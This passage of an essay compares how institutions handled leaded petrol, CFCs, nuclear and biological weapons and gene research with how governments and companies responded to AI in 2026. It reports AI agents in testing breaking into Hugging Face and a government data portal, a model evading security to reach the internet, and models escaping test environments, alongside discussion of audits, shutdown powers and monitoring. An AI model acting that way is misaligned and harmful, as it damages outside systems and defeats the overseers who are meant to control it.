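About two-thirds is still there after 40 years. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. If governments had waited to act until there was proof that people were dying, the effects would have lasted for most of another century.

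A substitute seems to help most when the companies that have to stop making the harmful product can make money from the substitute. Both lead and CFCs had substitutes, so their existence alone doesn't explain why the two cases differed. Refiners could make better petrol without lead at a higher cost, and engineers already knew in the 1920s that alcohol reduced knocking, but General Motors could profit from the patents on lead. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to sell the replacements, and it supported international limits from 1986.

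Independent measurement probably also mattered. Companies controlled most of the evidence about lead, whereas anyone with the right instruments could measure CFCs in the air. Such measurements can still expose violations. In 2018 scientists reported that the level of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected, which meant somebody was making it again. They traced much of the new production to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply within about two years.

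### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine have them today. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, so the lower number doesn't show that he was wrong, and his warning may have helped prevent that outcome.

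Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons came late. Scientists working on the American bomb warned of an arms race in June 1945, two months before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people. The United Nations discussed international control in 1946 without success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, after five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, all other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament.

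American protection and pressure, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Because bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, inspectors also had something to look for. Even so, Iraq concealed a large programme until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

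Preventing more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons is a different achievement from preventing their use, and the record on use is more worrying.

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, a single low-voltage switch seems to have prevented a nuclear explosion.
- During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its exhausted captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to.
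- In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more.

Historians dispute how close each of these incidents came to disaster. Launching a missile requires further orders, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. But nobody designed the system to depend on Arkhipov's temperament, so it is hard to give institutions all the credit for the outcome, and this case is at best a partial success.

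### A ban without inspectors

A 1925 agreement banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their production, and Japan used them against Chinese civilians in the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, also banned their development, production and stockpiling. By then the Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, had already begun to expand its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in research institutes that appeared to be civilian.

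In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors to check. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

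The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Negotiations to create a system of checks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. The argument has some merit, because a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. But without inspections, the convention mainly restrained those who wanted to obey it. It may also have strengthened the belief that such weapons are shameful, which could be why the Soviet Union hid its programme instead of boasting about it as it did with missiles.

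### Stopping before anyone is hurt

In 1974, before any known accident, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work continue under precautions matched to the risk, such as using secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

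The organisers had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money that the government could withdraw, and nobody would lose a market if the work was delayed by some months. The organisers also left out deliberate misuse, although the Soviet programme was growing at the time. Since no disaster followed, it's hard to tell whether the precautions prevented one or were unnecessary.

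In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating *mirror bacteria*, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria. They thought nobody could make them for at least ten years, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the scientists had themselves been working towards creating mirror bacteria and gave it up.

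The agreement to stop work toward mirror bacteria is one way around Collingridge's dilemma. Few careers and no industries depend on mirror bacteria, so stopping requires little sacrifice, and experts can describe the danger in advance because it follows closely from known biology. However, the agreement is voluntary and has not yet been tested by a laboratory that both wants to create mirror bacteria and could do so.

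| Technology | Danger recognised | Effective limits | Harm before limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | By 1924–25 | From the 1970s; worldwide for cars by 2021 | Decades of widespread poisoning |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987, stricter from 1990 | Thinner ozone layer, with more skin cancer |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1970, with gaps | Two cities destroyed; five declared nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | By 1925 | Ban from 1975, without inspection | Wartime attacks; Soviet violation and leak |
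| Combining DNA | Early 1970s | 1975–76 | None known |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Voluntary restraint only | None |

### Why the record looks better than it may be

None of these technologies ended civilisation, but six cases are too few to show much about how often one would. If each had an independent chance *q* of doing so, the chance of surviving all six would be (1 − *q*)^6, which is still about 5 per cent when *q* is 39 per cent. Surviving all six therefore could not confidently rule out a very high rate.

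Survivorship bias makes this worse. If a thousand civilisations each faced six such technologies with *q* at 39 per cent, about 50 would survive. Only those 50 would still have historians, all of whom would report a perfect record.

Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to describe them. But governments often keep them secret. Arkhipov's part in the submarine incident became widely known only in 2002, so any earlier count of near misses would have been too low. People also tend to forget dangers that never materialised, which has the opposite effect of making technologies seem more dangerous than they were.

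The choice of cases also affects the result. Adding asbestos and tobacco would make institutions look slower, and adding aircraft safety and vaccines would make them look better. The cases can still suggest which conditions make control easier, and these can be compared with the conditions for AI.

### How AI compares

AI has some of the features that make a technology easier to control. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need large numbers of chips from very few manufacturers. A datacentre that draws hundreds of megawatts is at least as easy to find as a uranium enrichment plant. Governments that wanted to limit training could therefore count chips and inspect datacentres.

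A finished model is much harder to control because it is a file, and copying a file leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China's government is already stealing models from American companies, which would give it fuller access than the US government has. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Finding so many weaknesses at a company known for caution suggests that a limit on training would not by itself contain existing models.

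AI is rather like nuclear material during training and more like a pathogen afterwards, so a treaty modelled on nuclear inspections could work during training but fail once it is over.

Powerful AI models are also harder to replace than refrigerator coolants. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a company that replaces its best model with a weaker one loses much of what customers pay for. The abilities that make a model useful, such as finding flaws in software or planning an experiment, also make it dangerous. Safer designs might reduce this conflict, but no company can yet sell AI that keeps all the benefits without the dangerous abilities.

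The history of lead is a reason to ask who produces the evidence about AI. AI companies test their own models, and they usually choose and pay the outsiders who check the results. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at METR, telling California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This pressure is milder than the influence the lead industry had through four decades of funding research, but in both cases the people evaluating a product depend on the companies that make it.

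### Promises and incidents

In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company had a reason, since pausing alone might hand the lead to a less careful developer. But if every company adopted this rule, only one with a significant lead would ever pause, and none would pause in a close race.

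In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and accessed the internet without authorisation, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into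 an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work when something goes wrong, but not that it will keep the work stopped. The lead industry also suspended sales after its workers died, then resumed them the following year when a committee raised no objection.

Anthropic's delay was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company postponed the main stage of training its next model from November until at least January and moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic may extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares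 began trading.

Six weeks is a short time even in AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. The delay could still matter if it allowed the company to fix a particular weakness, but it would not give a legislature time to pass a law.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposes that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

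Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each generation of models and must then wait before starting the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, to 134 days, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75 per cent, to 210 days. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments and argues that voluntary action isn't enough, because one company that refused to take part could endanger everyone.

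Critics doubt that Anthropic should be leading the race. Amodei thinks the company can pull rivals towards safer practices by being ahead, and says other companies take an interest in a practice when job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but replies that Anthropic's lead also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a public statement that goes further, accusing the company of using safety as branding while it weakened its pledges. The February change supports the claim about pledges, though the November delay at least shows that the company will make some sacrifices.

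### What governments did

Before the summer's incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed the narrower incident-reporting law in 2025. After the incidents, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up implementation of two newly signed laws on licensing and registering independent AI auditors.

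The resulting proposals appeared in November. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office gave as one reason dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The proposals would let the state

- set minimum safety standards for developers,
- license the auditors, and possibly assign them to companies,
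- cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and
- order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

Assigning auditors would address the pressure Saurous described, since an auditor would no longer need to please the company to get the next job. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would need compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control to order a shutdown, that developers could ask a court to suspend the order, and that officials would afterwards have to investigate what had gone wrong. A shutdown order could stop a model on a company's own servers, but it could do little about a stolen copy.

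Another proposal would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The existing law counts the deadline from when a developer discovers the incident. In the July attack, OpenAI did not realise that its agents were involved until a week after the attack had ended, so a 48-hour deadline counted from discovery would not have produced a report before then. Monitoring that detects an escape sooner would save more time than a shorter deadline.

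All this would need new legislation, and the state currently has no such shutdown power. Meanwhile, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks. The case should be a good test of Dickinson's claim that existing law can deal with new machines.

The federal government relied on an accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, which Mascellino describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits even if one test was far harder. Like other soft law, the accord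 works only as long as companies think it is worth following.

In September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow created in 1963, a year after one of the Soviet leader's messages during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly 12 hours to reach the Americans and be decoded.

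A hotline makes even more sense for AI in one respect. There is little doubt about which government launched a missile, but if AI agents attack a country's power grid, its government may not know whether another state sent them or a company lost control of them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it's unclear how either government could assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. A denial by telephone would be easy to fake, so the hotline would also need a way to share evidence.

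At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That wording is loose enough to cover an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and the analyst Kyle Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Still, early talks can be useful without producing a treaty, since the first nuclear hotline came seven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

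### Catching up or reacting

On a hopeful reading of 2026, institutions are catching up. Newsom ordered new plans about two months after the July attack, and his advisers delivered them two months later, whereas governments took 13 years to respond to the warning about ozone with an international agreement. Some rules were in place before the incidents or soon after, including California's reporting law and the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The incidents, though serious, did far less damage than the catastrophes people fear, so they may have served as the survivable warning that Haldane's theory requires.

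The less hopeful reading is that institutions are only reacting. Newsom rejected the broad bill when the danger was still a forecast, then returned to parts of it once it was in the news. OpenAI paused after its agents had escaped. The standard applied to CFCs and nuclear weapons is whether effective limits have arrived. By that standard, the American response so far is mostly a voluntary accord, some recommendations and a temporary delay at one company.

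The order of events fits the second reading better. But reacting can work, since the Montreal Protocol became strong partly in response to the ozone hole. With AI, there may not be enough time to react. Hashim and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the present course. Many other experts expect slower progress, but if he is right, even a response that takes a year could be too slow.

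Hashim argues that this is no reason to give up on policy, since Congress can move fast when it wants to and the states may move faster. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, and that in November's elections the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. California's legislature can pass a state law without those Republican votes, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December.
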